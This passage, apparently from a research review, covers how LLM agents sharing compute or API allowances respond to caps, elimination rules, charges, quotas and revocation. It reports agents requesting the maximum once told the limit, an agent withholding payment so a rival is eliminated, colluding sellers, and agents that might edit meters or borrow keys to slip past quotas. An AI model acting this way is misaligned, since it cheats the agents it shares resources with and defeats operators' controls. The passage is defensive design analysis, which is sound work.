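In a separate test, four agents shared 100 units of computing for a single round. No agent could request more than 30, but only some were told this limit. Among agents that needed less than 30, those that knew the limit were more likely to request exactly 30. The number of such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents pursued their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when they pursued the group's. Adding a sentence that told agents to request only what they needed brought both figures to zero. The limit alone could not have kept total requests within 100 units, because four agents could request 30 each,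 for a total of 120.

The same test also gives a reason for caution about prosocial agents. Without a cap, copies of GPT-4.1 Mini used the computing units at 99.7 percent efficiency when each served its own task, and at 82.5 percent when each served the group. Some of the copies serving the group had requested enough units for everybody. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis.

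### The same agents under five rules

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested how much a single clause can matter, which neither of those experiments shows. Chen kept the agents and the task fixed and changed only the rule about who suffers when the group fails. Three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to contribute a set amount to a common fund. If they fall short in a round, the rule may remove one of them, and if they are still short at the end, all the remaining agents are removed. Chen varied how the 12 units were divided and how much the group had to raise, which gave 228 situations. Seven models were tested in a total of 33,924 games.

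The table shows the average share of agents eliminated. Each column is a different rule about whom the group loses after a failed round.

| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
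| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing only the rule shifted losses by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Chen rightly concludes that no rule is a safe default, though waiting until the end was safest for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which did best when the richest agent was at risk. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation.

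Suppose the three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and have to raise 10. If nobody pays in the first round, the rule removes the agent with 1 unit. The other two must still raise 10 from their combined 11 units, so the removal saves them nothing. But under the standard prompt, the agents' goal was to survive and become the richest, and removing a rival can serve that goal. One agent planned to pay nothing so that the poorest would stay poorest and be eliminated.

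To find the cause, Chen tested GPT-5.1 without the sentence identifying who would be removed. In one-round games, the poorest agent's losses fell from 81 to 22 percent, and first-round payments rose from 29 to 129 percent of what the group needed. Chen attributes this to naming a victim rather than to the payoffs. But the richer agents could also tell from the deleted sentence that they were safe. Without it, even a selfish agent would pay more, because it might be the one removed. Neutral wording that kept the information made almost no difference, which suggests that the information mattered more than the tone.

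The protection weakened when the game lasted three rounds. The poorest agent was then eliminated 65 percent of the time even without the sentence, because the others worked out the rule from what had happened. This result bears on whether operators should keep rules secret. Reid and colleagues advise operators to hide the usage levels that trigger an automatic cut-off, so that agents can't game them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead publish every rule, and the position paper calls for sanctions that agents can interpret. If agents can infer a hidden rule from its effects, hiding it works only briefly, and it is safer to choose a limit that still works when everyone knows it.

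Chen's games include no agent set up to break the rules. In the example above, all five rules would fail if the agent with 6 units never contributed, because the other two have only 6 units between them and cannot raise 10, no matter which agent the rule removes.

### A shared daily allowance

Suppose five agents at one company share 1,000 calls a day to an outside service, and each normally needs 150. One of them would use far more if nothing stopped it. The company could respond in four ways.

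**A written request to be frugal** is easy to try. It helps with an agent that follows instructions and overuses the service only because nobody mentioned the limit, much as a sentence about the sustainable catch helped in GovSim. It does not stop a selfish agent or one stuck repeating the same failed call. It can also make agents too frugal. Unlike fish, unused calls do not carry over to the next day, so agents that each stop at 100 calls waste half the allowance.

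**A charge per call** stops a selfish agent when the next call is worth less to it than the charge. If its first 150 calls are worth 5 cents each and the rest 1 cent, a charge of 2 cents stops it at 150. On an unusual day when 300 calls are worth 5 cents, it can make all 300 without anyone approving an exception. This works only if the agent counts the charge as a cost. An agent stuck in a loop can use up all 1,000 calls and leave its owner with a $20 bill. A server can prevent this by cutting the agent off when its prepaid money runs out, but that limits the number of calls, as a quota does.

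**A quota enforced by the server** blocks an agent's 201st call even if the agent ignores the limit. Five quotas of 200 add up to the allowance, so one agent can't use up the 800 calls reserved for the other four. But on a busy day, an agent that needs 300 calls is refused the last 100 even if the others leave 200 unused. The company could instead guarantee each agent 150 calls and let all five share a reserve of 250. A runaway agent could then take 400, and the others would still have what they normally need.

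**Revocation** cancels the agent's access. It works on any agent, but only once someone carries it out. If the agent makes 100 calls a minute and a monitor checks every five minutes, the agent may make 500 calls before the monitor notices. The threat of losing access can also deter a selfish agent that will need the service later.

| Measure | Selfish agent | Uncapped agent | Unresponsive agent |
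| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written request | Continues | May use everything | Continues |
| Charge per call | Stops when a call is worth less than the charge | Stops only if it is selfish and the charge applies to it | Continues until the money or the calls run out |
| Server quota of 200 | Stops at 200 | Stops at 200 and is no longer uncapped | Stops at 200 |
| Revocation | May hold back, and stops once caught | Stops once the operator acts | Stops once the operator acts |

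An agent may get a second quota by starting another agent or obtaining a second access key, so the server should count calls from all the agents and keys under the responsible account together. The counter must also be stored where no agent can edit it, or it will fail like the guard that relied on the label.

### What may not carry over

A quota's arithmetic doesn't depend on how an agent reasons, so it holds on a real server as well as in a simulation. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated settlement where a central record accepts or refuses every action. They disabled parts of the inhabitants' decision-making, shut inhabitants down mid-task, replaced them all with a language model and fed them false information. Output rose and fell sharply, but the record never accepted an invalid action. One false message led to roughly 900 futile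 attempts in each run where the inhabitants trusted its source, and the record refused all 5,455 such attempts across the runs.

But the refusals did not prevent the wasted effort, and Marsden and colleagues note that they did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the record. Most of the evidence on hard limits has the same gap. An agent in a simulated fishery can only choose how much to catch, while an agent with access to a company's computers may be able to change the meter, borrow another agent's key or reach the same service another way.

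Findings about how agents behave are less secure. The groups were small, with two sellers in the market, three agents in Chen's games and four or five in the simulated pools and fisheries. Most games lasted 12 rounds or fewer, while an agent in use may make thousands of calls a day. More rounds give other members time to notice a cheat and the cheat time to find a loophole. Twelve simulated months also cannot show what happens after someone updates a model or changes its instructions.

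The simulated agents usually know the size of the stock and how fast it grows. A deployed agent may not learn that a shared allowance is running low until the service refuses a call, and it may not know who used the rest. Without that information, it can't work out a fair share or adjust to what the others take, so the service has to supply the figures or ration the allowance itself.

The roles came from prompts too. The greedy newcomer in GovSim was following its instructions, and Chen's prompt told the agents to become the richest. Few companies would write such instructions, so a real deviator is more likely to have a bug, a badly written task or instructions planted by an outsider. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that follows planted instructions may ignore its group's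 fines, so tests with greedy agents can make fines look more useful than they are.

Finally, in every simulation, the environment can carry out the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under an agreement, and open settings such as the public internet. Within one company, the operator can set a quota immediately. Under an agreement, the members first have to give someone that power, and on the open internet there may be nobody to give it to.

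Chen doesn't claim that the numbers from the games apply elsewhere, but a company can reuse the procedure. It would run its own agents under each candidate rule and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

### When copies deviate together

Much of the evidence on rule-breakers concerns one bad agent among several good ones. But companies often run many copies of the same model, which may all fail at once.

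Suppose each of the five agents sharing the allowance has a 5 percent chance of running out of control on any given day. The table compares agents that fail independently with copies that always fail together.

| Share of days with | Independent agents | Copies that fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one out of control | 22.6% | 5% |
| At least two out of control | 2.3% | 5% |
| All five out of control | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |

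Testing one agent at a time would give 5 percent for both groups. The copies have fewer bad days, but on those days no well-behaved agent is left to use less, report a violation or vote for a penalty. The server's quotas still work, because five quotas of 200 add up to 1,000 however many agents are out of control.

Using different models helps only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Mixing models also did not prevent collusion. Without rules, the mixed pairs in *Institutional AI* reached an average collusion level of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Different training can make agents less likely to share a mistake, but both sellers in a mixed pair still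 had the same reason to divide the market.

A company that tests its rules should therefore include a day on which every copy of the agent breaks them at once. It should also check what enforces the rules, because a monitor that decides when to revoke access may fail on the same day as the agents if it runs on the same model.
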